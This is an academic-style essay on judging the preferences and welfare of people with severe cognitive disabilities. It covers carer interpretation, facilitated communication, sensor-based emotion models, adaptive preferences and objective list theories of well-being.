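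Reid and colleagues (1999) tested person-centred plans, documents in which staff and others record what matters to a disabled person. The researchers offered adults with profound multiple disabilities the things listed in their plans and recorded how each person responded. The plans alone were an unreliable guide to what people preferred. Such plans are meant to stop institutions from treating everyone alike, but they can also give official standing to a mistaken guess.

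These studies don't show that carers know little, since they were small and mostly compared staff's judgments with tests of particular objects. A mother may know that her son likes a hand on his shoulder when he is falling asleep, which a test of objects would not reveal. Kinross, writing for the Toronto children's hospital Holland Bloorview, reports on Sam Noyek, a doctoral student who used photos and videos of everyday life to identify emotions in nine children and young people with severe motor and communication impairments. Noyek regards parents as "high-quality interpreters" whom researchers have wrongly left out, since parents see the child at home, at school and in the park.

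*Machine-learning-based investigation on classifying binary and multiclass behavior outcomes of children* (2021) contains an example that shows how such interpretation works and how it can go wrong. A patient with profound disabilities is making sounds and moving his right leg. His caregiver sees that it is 11:40, decides that he is hungry and tells him she will prepare lunch. He stops, and she takes this as confirmation. She may well be right, but he might have stopped because she came over and spoke to him, in which case he would have stopped whatever she said. She based much of her interpretation on the time, and since he presumably ate the lunch, nothing prompted her to revise it.

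She could find out more by varying her response. If she sometimes went over and talked to him without bringing food, and he kept moving his leg until food arrived, hunger would be the better explanation. Few carers have time for such experiments, but one who has watched a man for ten years has seen many happen by accident, such as when lunch was late.

Carers' ratings of a person's whole life are harder to check than their guesses about what the person wants for lunch. Researchers usually give the same questionnaire to people who can answer it and to staff who answer on their behalf. Rapley, Ridgway and Beyer (1998), in *Staff: staff and staff: client reliability*, did this on a small scale with a standard quality of life questionnaire. Staff and clients agreed poorly, and staff overestimated how independent the clients were. The clients must have had milder disabilities than Sesha, or they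 could not have answered. Ratings of her life cannot be checked this way, and it would be optimistic to assume that staff judge better for people who cannot answer.

Researchers often report how closely observers agree. In Lancioni's study, two people scored the same videos for signs of happiness and, for every participant, agreed on an average of more than 93 per cent of intervals. That is a good result, but it shows only that they saw the same smiles, and both could be wrong about what those smiles meant if, for example, a man smiles when he is anxious.

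A well-known figure for the accuracy of surrogates concerns patients who could decide for themselves, not people with severe cognitive disabilities. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked the patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time; on a yes-or-no question, tossing a coin would be right half the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed the subject with them.

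The 68 per cent figure measures how often a surrogate's prediction matches a patient's answer. Sesha has never been able to give an answer, so the figure does not apply to her, and we cannot infer from it that her surrogates must do a little worse. If she has no view on whether she would want to be put on a ventilator, there is nothing for a surrogate to predict correctly. The surrogates in those studies could also draw on a patient's earlier wishes, whereas Sesha's family has only her reactions to things that have happened to her.

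For smaller questions, the people around Dee can collect their own evidence. The manager choosing between a minibus and an evening carer needed to know whether Dee's proxy had a better than one in three chance of being right, and she could not learn this from any published figure. But she could arrange a few drives and a few evenings of music, and ask someone who does not know the proxy's prediction to record when Dee becomes distressed.

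### When the interpreter is the author

Facilitated communication, which produced the college-level papers in Wong's example, shows how badly sincere interpreters can be mistaken. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an American professor of special education, brought it to the United States around 1990. People who had never spoken began to produce fluent sentences, and sometimes poetry, while a helper supported their hand or arm. It appeared to families that a son whom doctors had considered profoundly disabled had been following their conversations for years.

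A simple experiment can establish who is writing. The tester shows the disabled person a picture that the helper cannot see and asks what it is. If the person is the author, the helper's not seeing the picture should not affect the answer. In another version, each sees a picture hidden from the other, so the person might see a key while the helper sees a cup. If the typed answer is "cup", it came from the helper.

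In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested the technique with 12 autistic people and nine helpers at a centre in New York State that already used it. Nobody typed the right answer when the helper had not seen the picture. When the autistic person and the helper saw different pictures, some of the typed words named the helper's picture. Other researchers repeatedly got the same result.

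Defenders replied that the tests were hostile and made people anxious, or that people who struggle to find words do badly when someone demands a particular one. Anxiety could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not why a person would type the name of a picture that only the helper had seen.

The helpers in facilitated communication moved the other person's hand without noticing, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board, and many were distressed to learn it. By then the typed messages had led to decisions about schooling and medical care, and some contained accusations that parents had committed sexual abuse. In a 2018 position statement, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association calls facilitated communication a discredited technique that "should not be used", because the messages are the helper's. In a separate statement from the same year, it also advises against the rapid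 prompting method, in which the helper holds the letter board instead of the person's arm.

These statements do not apply to devices that a person works alone. Someone who selects words with her own finger or gaze, while nobody touches her or moves the board, is speaking for herself. Ignoring her because other people's messages were fake would be a serious wrong.

The same kind of test would work on ordinary interpretation. A colleague could film Sesha's face while she listens to either a piece of music that her carers say she loves or one they say she is indifferent to, then show the carers the film without sound and ask which piece was playing. If the carers do well across about twenty films, their reading of her face deserves considerable trust. If they do no better than chance, they have perhaps been reading the situation rather than her face, like the caregiver who looked at the clock.

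### Sensors and their labels

Engineers hope that sensors can pick up signals that carers miss. In 2020, Slapničar, Dovgan and colleagues used a wristband to record the pulse of people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (*Mental State Estimation of People with PIMD using Physiological Signals*). Caregivers and specialists in special education watched videos of the sessions and marked when the person seemed pleased, displeased or neutral, and the researchers trained a program to predict these labels from the pulse. Labelled recordings were available for only two people. The best program matched the label on 62 per cent of 30-second segments, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the most common label. It scored 48 per cent at telling a protest from a comment or a demand, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing the most common one.

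The researchers had to leave out 145 of their 417 segments because nobody had labelled the person's state in them. They therefore tested the program only on moments that caregivers thought they could already read, although caregivers would mostly want help with the moments they can't read.

In the preprint *Development and Implementation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Emotions*, Vowles, Patterson and Davies (2025) built a model from recordings of 32 people without disabilities watching music videos. They then applied it to nine children and young people with severe motor and communication impairments, who looked at pictures while sensors measured their pulse and the electrical conductance of their skin. Four of the nine could name their feelings with a communication device, and caregivers rated the responses of those who could not. They report that the model picked the right emotion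 out of six 14.81 per cent of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would. It was right for only one of the nine, on 3 of that participant's 13 usable recordings.

Leaving out the participants for whom the model never succeeded raised its accuracy to 33 per cent, but excluding failures would raise any method's accuracy. A more useful finding is that only five of the ten people tested, one of whom had no disability, produced any usable recordings. Vowles and colleagues suggest building a separate model for each person, which makes sense for people whose bodies and habits differ so much, though it requires many hours of recording from each.

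Eye tracking records what a person looks at without a carer having to interpret her behaviour. Cavadini, Courbois and Gentaz (2022), in *Eye-tracking-based experimental paradigm to assess social-emotional abilities in young individuals*, adapted tasks from research on infants for nine young people with profound disabilities and measured which images on a screen they preferred to look at. But people look at what surprises or frightens them as well as at what they like, so a long look needs a follow-up, such as letting the person switch the image on with her gaze and seeing whether she keeps doing it.

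A stress alarm has the more modest aim of letting staff step in before distress turns into self-harm or aggression. *Impact of real-time stress monitoring in people with an intellectual disability*, by Meiland, Adam and colleagues, describes a test of one such alarm, called HUME, with 12 people in long-term care. Such an alarm could be valuable even if it didn't show the cause of the stress, though staff would still have to work out whether the person was in pain, frightened or bothered by noise.

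More data and newer models will probably improve on these results, since two people and one wristband are not much to learn from. The labels are a harder problem. Suppose that a carer is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a man is pleased, that a model matches the carer's label 90 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The model is then right about the man whenever both are right or both are wrong:

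0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

A developer could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy for a device that is less accurate than the carer. With enough recordings, a model trained on a carer's interpretations may average out her random mistakes and do better than she does, but it will still learn her consistent ones. If she always mistakes a grimace of pain for a grin, so will the model, and its readings will seem to confirm hers.

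Researchers could check a model's predictions against a person's behaviour rather than a carer's opinion, as behavioural psychologists did when they used items as rewards. If a woman likes a song, as the model predicts, she should press a switch to hear it again if she is able to.

### From pudding to surgery

These methods work best when a person can experience each option within a few minutes, repeatedly, and with no lasting harm if she dislikes it. Foods, objects and music meet those conditions, as does company, at least in short spells. A woman may also show clearly that she hates having her hair washed, and a carer who tries a jug instead of the shower will soon know whether it helps.

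A choice of where to live only partly meets the conditions. Staff can test how someone responds to noise, to a garden and to each possible housemate, and they can take her to stay for several weekends. If she screams whenever the television is on, that is strong evidence against a house where it is always on. But a weekend visit may go badly because the place is new, or well because her sister came along. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh a quiet bedroom against living an hour further from her family. Nobody can offer her that choice directly, because it depends on whether visits take place over years she may be unable to imagine.

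Preference assessment cannot establish whether a person wants surgery. A man who needs a hip operation cannot try it first, and he will probably resist the needle whether or not the operation would help him. The surgeon can still learn a good deal from his behaviour. He may cry out when he is turned in bed, and he may have stopped rocking to music since the hip got worse. These signs of pain and lost pleasure belong in any decision about him, but they are not a preference for or against the operation. Anyone who records his struggling as a refusal, or his calm after sedation as consent, attributes to him a view he may never have had.

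## Adaptive preferences: when contentment is weak evidence

An adaptive preference is one shaped by poor options, so satisfying it may be weak evidence that a person is doing well. A woman with a severe cognitive disability may be delighted by a second biscuit because her home offers her no other pleasure. Her carers can understand her likes and dislikes correctly and still not know whether she has enough. Everyone adjusts their wants to what they can get, usually without harm, and philosophers disagree about what makes some of these adjustments suspect.

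### Four definitions

Jon Elster, whose work in the early 1980s started the discussion, modelled adaptive preferences on Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes he wants and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the fox came to this opinion. Wanting what he cannot have is painful, and he escapes the pain by losing the desire, without noticing why. A fox who admitted that the grapes were too high and deliberately acquired a taste for lower fruit would not be irrational. Ingrid Robeyns points out in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster's definition describes a process and does not depend on any view of what is good for the fox.

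Sen had in mind people who have never had much. He wrote that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still be happy if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells his best-known example, which uses Indian health data from 1944, after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although the widows were worse nourished. The widows may have expected so little that poor health seemed normal, in which case they need not have fooled themselves as the fox did.

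Nussbaum judges a preference by what it is for. She argues, against Elster, that many unconscious adjustments are harmless or good, as when an adult no longer hopes to be the world's best opera singer. She thinks we need an account of the central goods that people have a right to expect to tell these adjustments from the bad ones. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, notes that Nussbaum never defines adaptive preferences and relies on examples. Roughly, a preference is adaptive if someone does not want an item on the list of capabilities because of injustice, ignorance or habit. Wanting an item merely out of habit is not suspect. SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, made videos to show women what else they could do. Nussbaum says that if the videos had instead taught women to hide indoors or to expect beatings, nobody would think that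 they had corrected anyone's preferences.

Serene Khader (2011) defines an adaptive preference as one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in circumstances bad for her flourishing, and that we do not think she would have formed in good ones. An oppressed woman who prefers pineapple to mango meets only the second condition. A prosperous climber who risks his life for fun does not meet that condition. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing basic and rather vague so that people from different cultures are more likely to agree on it.

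Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl, Meena, has never been to school and says girls don't need it. If she once longed to go, her parents refused, and she now finds schoolgirls silly without seeing why, all four writers would be suspicious of her preference. If no girl in her village has ever gone and she has never thought about going, she has no frustrated desire, so Elster's definition does not cover her, but the other three do. If she had instead spent years at a good school, with every encouragement, and come away with the same opinion, Khader would accept it. Nussbaum's view is less clear. Terlazzo finds nothing in Nussbaum's early work that rules out a broad reading, on which any failure to value an item on her list is adaptive, though all her examples involve people whom injustice has deprived. If Meena merely decides that mangoes she cannot reach are sour, only Elster would call her preference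 adaptive.

### What the idea does for a list of capabilities

Sen's widows are a problem for the view that justice consists in satisfying people's existing preferences. That view implies that the malnourished women had a weaker claim to doctors than the better-fed men, because the women minded their condition less. Hardly anyone will accept this, so what a society owes people cannot depend only on how satisfied they are.

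This does not yet favour capabilities over Rawls's primary goods or an equal share of income. To justify a list of capabilities, Nussbaum also needs the claim that nobody can identify distorted preferences without already knowing what people should be able to have. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that her list contains items that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves and that many still do not pursue. She softens this by making opportunity the goal, so that a woman who prefers to stay at home may do so. In a 2015 talk, *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, she adds that having the capabilities prevents people from forming "pessimistic adaptive preferences".

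Nussbaum's cases are mostly women in poverty. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, she talked to women who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this was bad, since they had never known anything else. Other women she describes believed that men were entitled to more education and better health care. Her critics are largely the ones who extend the idea to disability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes reasons that if health and the use of the senses are on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, Nussbaum must think that a blind woman who is glad to be blind is content with something worse than she should have. Nussbaum does not draw this conclusion, and Begon quotes her insisting that disabled people can have "the entire range" of central capabilities. Begon also rejects Barnes's inference. She argues that using one's senses need not mean using all five, so a blind woman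 who delights in sound and touch has that capability and values it.

Critics also suspect that the case for Nussbaum's list is circular. The list is supposed to be what people with reliable preferences would agree on, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours the list, so any objection to an item is discounted. This would defeat the case if the list rested on agreement, but Nussbaum gives the moral argument for an item priority over people's desires when the two conflict.

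That avoids the circularity, but it changes how she can use the idea of adaptive preferences. If an argument about dignity has already established the list, adaptive preferences add no support to it. They explain why some people reject an item, and the explanation will convince only those who accept the item on other grounds. Sen's example is stronger because a doctor can find malnutrition in a widow without consulting anyone's list, whereas no such examination shows that a woman who has no interest in politics is missing something.

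### Defending the preference and the person

Some philosophers see little wrong with adaptive preferences in general. Donald Bruckner has argued that many are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person who has them endorses them on reflection. Most people can think of an example from their own lives, such as a job they took because it was the only one available and grew to love.

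Ben Colburn argues that the fox's preference goes wrong because his real reason for it is hidden from him and could not remain his reason if he saw it, since being out of reach does not make grapes sour. Begon gives the example of a woman who dropped science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She does not share his opinion of women, so she could not accept it as her reason. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences that people form this way. He is right that a bad origin does not necessarily make a preference bad. If the woman became a historian and has her own good reasons for loving history, her teacher's prejudice no longer matters to how she should live.

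Endorsement on reflection is a limited test, though. Someone who has thoroughly absorbed the idea that she deserves little will endorse her own low expectations. The test also cannot show whether Sesha's preferences are adaptive, because she cannot consider how she came to like something.

In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), Barnes argued that disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature, though it can be a harm in a restricted sense. Her book *The Minority Body* (2016) relies heavily on physically disabled people who say they value being disabled. Readers often dismiss such statements as expressing adaptive preferences, and Barnes has three replies. First, if limited options made a preference suspect, we should also distrust men who are content with being unable to give birth. Second, calling the preference adaptive assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.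 Third, disbelieving people because they belong to a stigmatised group is what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge.

The reply that an argument assumes the point in dispute can be made against both sides. Campbell and Stramondo, reviewing *The Minority Body*, largely agree with Barnes but observe that nobody may assume the preferences are *not* adaptive either, if that depends on thinking that disability is not bad. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, separates claims that Barnes tends to conflate. A deaf woman is a very good authority on whether she is happy being deaf, but a weaker one on whether she would have been happier hearing, because she has not tried it. A hearing man is in the same position about deafness. Begon's review, *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018), adds that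 Barnes considers the harm of wrongly labelling a preference adaptive but not the harm of never using the label. People who have got used to mistreatment may get no redress, on the ground that nobody complained.

Something like the injustice Barnes describes can also happen to Sesha, even though Barnes limits her book to physical disability and Sesha makes no statements that anyone could disbelieve. A visitor who sees Sesha laugh at a song but thinks she can't really be happy, because nobody with her disabilities could be, is dismissing the evidence out of prejudice.

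### A poor guide to what a person is owed

Begon's main answer to Barnes is that "adaptive" has two meanings. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally. It is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what society owes her. A kidnap victim's preference to stay with a captor she has grown fond of is adaptive in both senses, since she would be better off wanting her freedom and getting it, and she is entitled to it. The fox's preference is adaptive only in the first sense, because he would be better off wanting the grapes and reaching them but isn't entitled to them.

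Unlike the fox's preference, the widows' preferences may be rational. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or may count on them to support her later. Her preference is rational in her circumstances and serves her interests, but it is no reason to give her less food or medicine than a man who complains. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon makes the same point about a disabled student who turns down university because the universities she could attend are inaccessible and unwelcoming. Her choice is sensible, but she would have preferred an accessible and welcoming university. A minister who cited her choice as proof that disabled people do not want degrees would be making a mistake about justice, even if he did not doubt her intelligence.

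Begon also offers a way to tell when a preference is justice adaptive. If someone says that a central capability does not matter, her opinion should influence the list only if she has had that capability, whereas Nussbaum would require her to value it. Begon's test is less circular, because if a woman has had economic independence and thinks little of it, her dissent now counts. The current list still determines which experiences people need before their dissent counts, but it can change in response to what they say.

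Begon's distinction between two kinds of adaptation is the most useful idea in the debate, because it lets us doubt contentment as evidence of what people are owed without insulting those who are content. People who believe that justice consists only in satisfying preferences cannot separate a person's interests from her entitlements, so for them the two kinds of adaptation are the same. Begon also sets severe cognitive impairment aside in both articles. Her test would permanently deny Sesha any say about the list of capabilities, since Sesha will never have the capability for practical reason. That matters little, as Sesha has no opinion about the list. It matters much more that the distinction lets us trust Sesha's pleasure completely as a sign of how she feels without treating it as a measure of what the agency that serves her should provide.

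### How satisfied disabled people are

Begon cites a growing body of evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. The findings vary more than this suggests. In 1999 the sociologists Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people in the United States. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", because outsiders expect such lives to be miserable. The result contradicts that expectation, but nearly half of the group did not rate their lives so favourably.

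Interviewing people only once cannot show what a disability changed. Richard Lucas (2007) used two national surveys that questioned the same people year after year, and found 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled during the surveys. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little in the years that followed, so most of them did not adapt. But because they had lost abilities they once had, their experience is a poor guide to the life of someone who has been disabled from birth.

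Bruno and colleagues (2011) studied people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and communicate mainly by moving their eyes. They sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 65 whose answers about quality of life were usable, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy, and those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Unhappy people may have been less likely to reply. Marsh points to a more troubling result, that 58 per cent did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped.

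High satisfaction would not by itself show that these people have adaptive preferences. A paralysed man who gives up football, takes up chess and comes to love it has adapted in the ordinary sense, and his satisfaction is as genuine as anyone's. There is also less evidence that deprivation makes people want less than the famous examples suggest. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a British study of people born in 1970, which found that past disadvantage strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to. But David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the idea that poor people adapt to poverty.

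Almost none of this evidence comes from people with severe cognitive disabilities, because nearly all of it depends on answering questions. Even research on intellectual disability mostly leaves them out. Emerson and Hatton (2008) analysed how 1,273 English adults with intellectual disabilities rated their own well-being, but could include only people able to answer for themselves. Some of those answers are doubtful too, because Carol Sigelman and colleagues showed in 1981 that many people with intellectual disabilities say yes to a question and then yes to its opposite, for example that they are usually happy and that they are usually sad. For people who cannot answer at all, researchers rely on carers' ratings, which have the weaknesses already described. Nobody knows how satisfied people with profound disabilities are with their lives, or whether most of them have a view of their lives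 as a whole.

### Adapting without an alternative in mind

If people with severe cognitive disabilities have no view of what they could expect from life, it is unclear how they could have adapted it. Elster's fox has to want the grapes, notice that he cannot have them and suffer as a result. A woman who cannot imagine living anywhere but her present home has not come to dislike the alternatives because they are out of reach. Sen's widows needed less than the fox, but they still needed expectations and some idea of what was normal for women like them.

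Khader's definition of an adaptive preference requires nothing of the person except the preference. We ask whether better conditions would have led her to want something else, and she need not be able to ask this herself. Often they would not have. Sesha does not want to vote, but no improvement in her upbringing would have made her want to, so her indifference is not adaptive. Her love of music is not suspect either, since it is good for her and she would very probably have had it anywhere. The doubtful cases are people who want less than they easily might have wanted. If a man has spent every afternoon of his life in a day room and seems content there, we have good reason to think he would have liked a garden or a swimming pool if he had known one.

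Preferences can also adapt in a simple way that does not require imagining anything. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs given electric shocks they could not stop often failed to escape later shocks, even when they only had to jump a low barrier. Nussbaum cites this research in her writing on animals as evidence that they too can have adaptive preferences. Something similar can happen in a care home. Suppose a woman used to shout when she wanted company, and nobody came. After some months she stopped, and her file now records that she enjoys being alone. She stopped because shouting did not bring anyone, without having any theory about what she was missing.

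Seligman and Maier revised their explanation in 2016. They concluded that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged bad events, and that it has to learn that it can control them. If this is also true of people, someone who has never had any control may be passive without having given anything up. Either way, staff can answer even the woman's smallest sound at once, every time, for several weeks, and see whether she begins to call for them again. If she does, the file was wrong about her. If she turns away when they come, perhaps she really does like being alone.

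### A man who will not leave

Frank, an invented case, is 52. He has a severe cognitive disability and understands a few spoken words. His parents took him to a large institution when he was four, and he has lived on the same ward since he was a boy. The institution is about to close, and a social worker has found him a place in a house with three other men. On the day of the move he grips the door frame and screams until the staff give up.

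The staff don't have enough evidence to conclude that Frank wants to stay, and the social worker doesn't have enough to conclude that he has adapted to a bad life and does not know what is good for him. He may be clinging to the ward because he has never had food and warmth anywhere else. He may be afraid of change, in which case he would scream just as loudly if he were moved to the next ward. Or he may have a settled liking for something on the ward, perhaps the night nurse or a man he has sat beside for thirty years, and would still choose to stay after getting to know the house. More than one of these could be true.

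His screaming hardly helps to decide between them, because all three would produce it. If we start by thinking them equally likely, and each gives an 80 per cent chance of a scene like the one at the door, they are still equally likely after the scene. We need observations that would differ depending on which of the three is true, and staff could collect some of them in a couple of months.

| | He lacks experience | He fears change | He has a settled liking |
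|---|---|---|---|
| First visits to the house | Wary, then curious | Distressed | Looks for whatever he misses |
| After several visits with a carer he knows | Finds things there that he enjoys | Distress fades as the visits become routine | Goes on looking for what he misses |
| A new bedroom on his old ward | Little reaction | Distressed again | Little reaction, if he keeps what he likes |
| Back on the ward after a week away | May look for things he had at the house | Upset by another change | Plainly pleased, every time |

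Suppose that Frank is relaxed at the house by the sixth visit. Suppose also that the chance of this was 70 per cent if he lacked experience, 70 per cent if he feared change and 20 per cent if he has a settled liking for the ward. The probability of a settled liking then falls from one in three to 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2), or one in eight. These figures are invented, but staff need to make the same comparison. If he keeps looking for the night nurse, he may be attached to her rather than to the building. She could visit, or the man he sits beside could move with him.

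Khader warns that people who look for adaptive preferences often mistake a real constraint for a state of mind. The institution may have a warm pool, for example, while the house has only a shower. Frank would then be right to prefer the institution in that respect, and the remedy would be to find him a pool.

Studies suggest that people usually gain skills after leaving institutions. In the late 1970s, a federal court ordered the removal of residents from Pennhurst, a large institution in Pennsylvania, and James Conroy and Valerie Bradley followed them for about five years. Most had severe or profound disabilities, and about half did not speak. Those who moved to small homes gained more everyday skills than similar residents who stayed. In Australia, Louise Young (2006) compared 30 matched pairs of people who had left an institution, with one member of each pair moving to an ordinary house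 and the other to a cluster of homes on a single site. Both groups gained skills and choices over two years, and the people in ordinary houses gained more.

The wider evidence is mostly favourable. Agnes Kozma and colleagues (2009) reviewed 68 articles on where people with intellectual disabilities live. People in small community homes mostly did better than those in large institutions on choice, friendships, family contact and taking part in local life. Results for problem behaviour, medication and mortality were mixed or worse. In the 1990s David Strauss and colleagues reported more deaths than expected among people who had left California's institutions, a finding that other researchers disputed. Frank's social worker should therefore make sure he would have good medical care at the house before she addresses his attitude to it.

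At Pennhurst, most relatives opposed the moves beforehand and approved of them afterwards. Larson and Lakin (1991) found much the same in a review of research on parents. The parents' earlier satisfaction with the institution was sincere. For many, it was the only place that had ever agreed to take their child. Their later satisfaction might equally be an adjustment to what they now had, but it deserves more weight because by then they had seen both arrangements.

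These studies rarely establish what the residents preferred. Researchers mostly measured skills, activities and choices, often by asking staff, and a resident can gain skills in a house he dislikes. Still, the averages show that resistance like Frank's is a poor reason to abandon the move before he has had a proper chance to know the house.

Suppose Frank has had that chance, over many visits and a long stay, and he still heads for the ward whenever he can. His liking for it then looks settled, and moving him for good would take away something he values that nobody may be able to replace. That is a strong reason to keep as much of his old life together as possible, whatever a court might make of his contentment. But it doesn't justify sending another four-year-old to live on the ward, or give us reason to think Frank was owed nothing better at that age.

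## Objective lists of what is good for a person

Frank may never have wanted a garden or a friend from outside the ward, because he grew up without either. Objective list theorists can easily say what he missed, since they think certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Those who think a life goes well when people get what they prefer will find it hard to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the name "objective list theory" to Derek Parfit and gives the goods that philosophers most often list: happiness and pleasure, achievement, worthwhile knowledge, deep personal relationships, autonomy, aesthetic experience and virtue.

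According to *Adaptation and illness severity* (2023), objective list theories usually hold that something can be good for a person whatever her attitude to it, and that there is more than one basic good. Some philosophers drop the second claim and treat hedonism as a list with one item. Since most lists include pleasure, an objective list theorist can agree that Sesha's delight in music is good for her, while holding that other things are good for her too.

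### How an objective list differs from a list of capabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Nussbaum an influential objective list theorist, and her ten capabilities overlap considerably with the goods usually found on objective lists. But her list sets out what a society must secure for its citizens, while an objective list theory describes what makes a life go well for the person living it and leaves open who, if anyone, must provide it. An objective list theory also counts what a person actually has, so friendship benefits someone who has friends, not someone who merely could have made some.

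Most objective list theorists let one good make up for another, which Nussbaum's thresholds rule out. They usually deny that friendship and knowledge can be measured in a common unit, but people can still judge that a life with many friends and little learning is better than one with much learning and few friends.

Nora, a hypothetical woman of 40, has a severe cognitive disability. She understands simple offers and answers by nodding or shaking her head. She knows the garden at her house well. Every morning a carer opens the door and offers to go out with her, but Nora shakes her head and stays in the kitchen, where she and another resident make each other laugh.

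On Nussbaum's view, the staff should keep offering Nora the garden. Contact with plants and nature is on Nussbaum's list, but Nora has a real opportunity for it and may turn it down. An objective list theorist who counts the enjoyment of nature as a good would say that access to the garden does Nora no good while she stays inside, which is a reason to coax her out, perhaps by serving coffee there. The same theorist might decide that the laughter in the kitchen with the other resident is better for Nora than the garden, and advise the staff to leave her there. If that resident moved away, the theorist's advice would change but Nussbaum's would not. The theorist would need a further argument to show that Nora is owed a garden, or that the staff may press her to use it.

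Sesha cannot go anywhere unless someone takes her, so it is more useful to count what she actually has than what is available to her. A home could report that every resident has access to music even if nobody ever played any for her. Nussbaum would rightly reply that Sesha has no real opportunity to hear music in that case, but an inspector would have to find out how much music she hears to show this.

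### Which goods can she have?

Wilkinson and Zayegh (2020), in *Valuing life and evaluating suffering in infants with life-limiting illness*, apply two well-known lists to Esther, a baby with a severe brain malformation. They assume that she will die in childhood and that her mind will never develop beyond an infant's. James Griffin's list consists of accomplishment, agency, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships, and Esther might have the last two. She might have none of Parfit's examples, which are knowledge, moral goodness, rational activity, the growth of one's abilities, having children and raising them well, and appreciating true beauty. Wilkinson and Zayegh count the missing goods as benefits she would not get rather than as harms, so lacking them does not make her life bad but leaves less to offset any pain.

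The result also depends on how one describes each good. McMahan denies that people with the most profound impairments can have deep personal relations, and elsewhere he ties intimacy to deep mutual understanding. Wilkinson and Zayegh think that most newborns already have a deep relationship with their parents. Sesha hugs her parents and responds with joy to affection, so she has the good of a close relationship if its value lies in loving and being loved, but she has much less of it if the value lies in knowing another person's mind.

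Describing a good more broadly allows more people to have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum's early lists included the use of "the five senses", which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. She later wrote simply of using the senses. One could describe knowledge and autonomy more broadly too. A man who has learned that his coat means a walk knows something worth knowing, and a woman who picks one of two records has some control over her evening. But they have these goods only to a small degree, and a broad description should not obscure that.

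Campbell, Nyholm and Walter (2021), in *Disability and the Goods of Life*, compare four kinds of disability, including intellectual disability, with four goods: happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement. They argue that prominent forms of impairment are in principle compatible with all four. Dunkle (2024), in *Disability and Achievement*, objects that measuring an achievement by the effort it takes trivialises achievement. On that measure, a man who struggles all morning to put on a sock achieves as much as a surgeon who struggles all morning to save a patient. Dunkle agrees that many disabilities do not restrict achievement, but defends the claim with a different account of achievement. Someone with a profound disability who learns to start her own music has achieved something on any sensible account, though she will probably not achieve much else of the kind.

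Any list meant to cover everyone should include pleasure, affection and play, and not as lesser substitutes for goods that some people cannot have. If asked what makes their lives good, most adults would name the people they love well before their knowledge. A list without affection would be a poor one even for highly educated people.

### One theory for everyone?

In *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), Lin argues that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that has a welfare. This view, invariabilism, rules out putting knowledge on most people's list but not on Sesha's. Lin grants that the opposing view, variabilism, seems natural because beings with a welfare differ so greatly, but he argues that these differences do not support it. He also argues that accepting invariabilism rules out many current theories of welfare.

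A single theory of well-being can apply to very different lives. If hedonism is true, it can be true of both a dog and a philosopher, although they enjoy different things. Similarly, knowledge could be good for everyone who has it, even if some people can acquire very little.

A variabilist can reply that calling something good for a person is pointless if she could never have it. On this view, a woman with a profound disability might have her own short list of goods, and her life might contain nearly all of them. Suppose we could score each of Griffin's five goods out of ten, and she has 8 for enjoyment, 8 for relationships and 1 for each of the other three.

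| | Her own list (enjoyment and relationships) | The common list (all five goods) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 out of 20 (80%) | 19 out of 50 (38%) |
| After she makes a new friend | 17 out of 20 (85%) | 20 out of 50 (40%) |

Suppose that, instead of making a friend, she has therapy that raises her understanding from 1 to 3, enough to bring her under the common list. A variabilist who goes by percentages must say that her welfare has fallen from 80 to 42 per cent, although she has gained understanding and lost nothing. Lin raised the same difficulty with his example of a growing baby. The variabilist could go by totals, which rise from 16 to 21, but then the earlier 16 was a low score, and we can no longer call her life nearly complete. Invariabilism avoids the problem because her score on the common list rises from 19 to 21.

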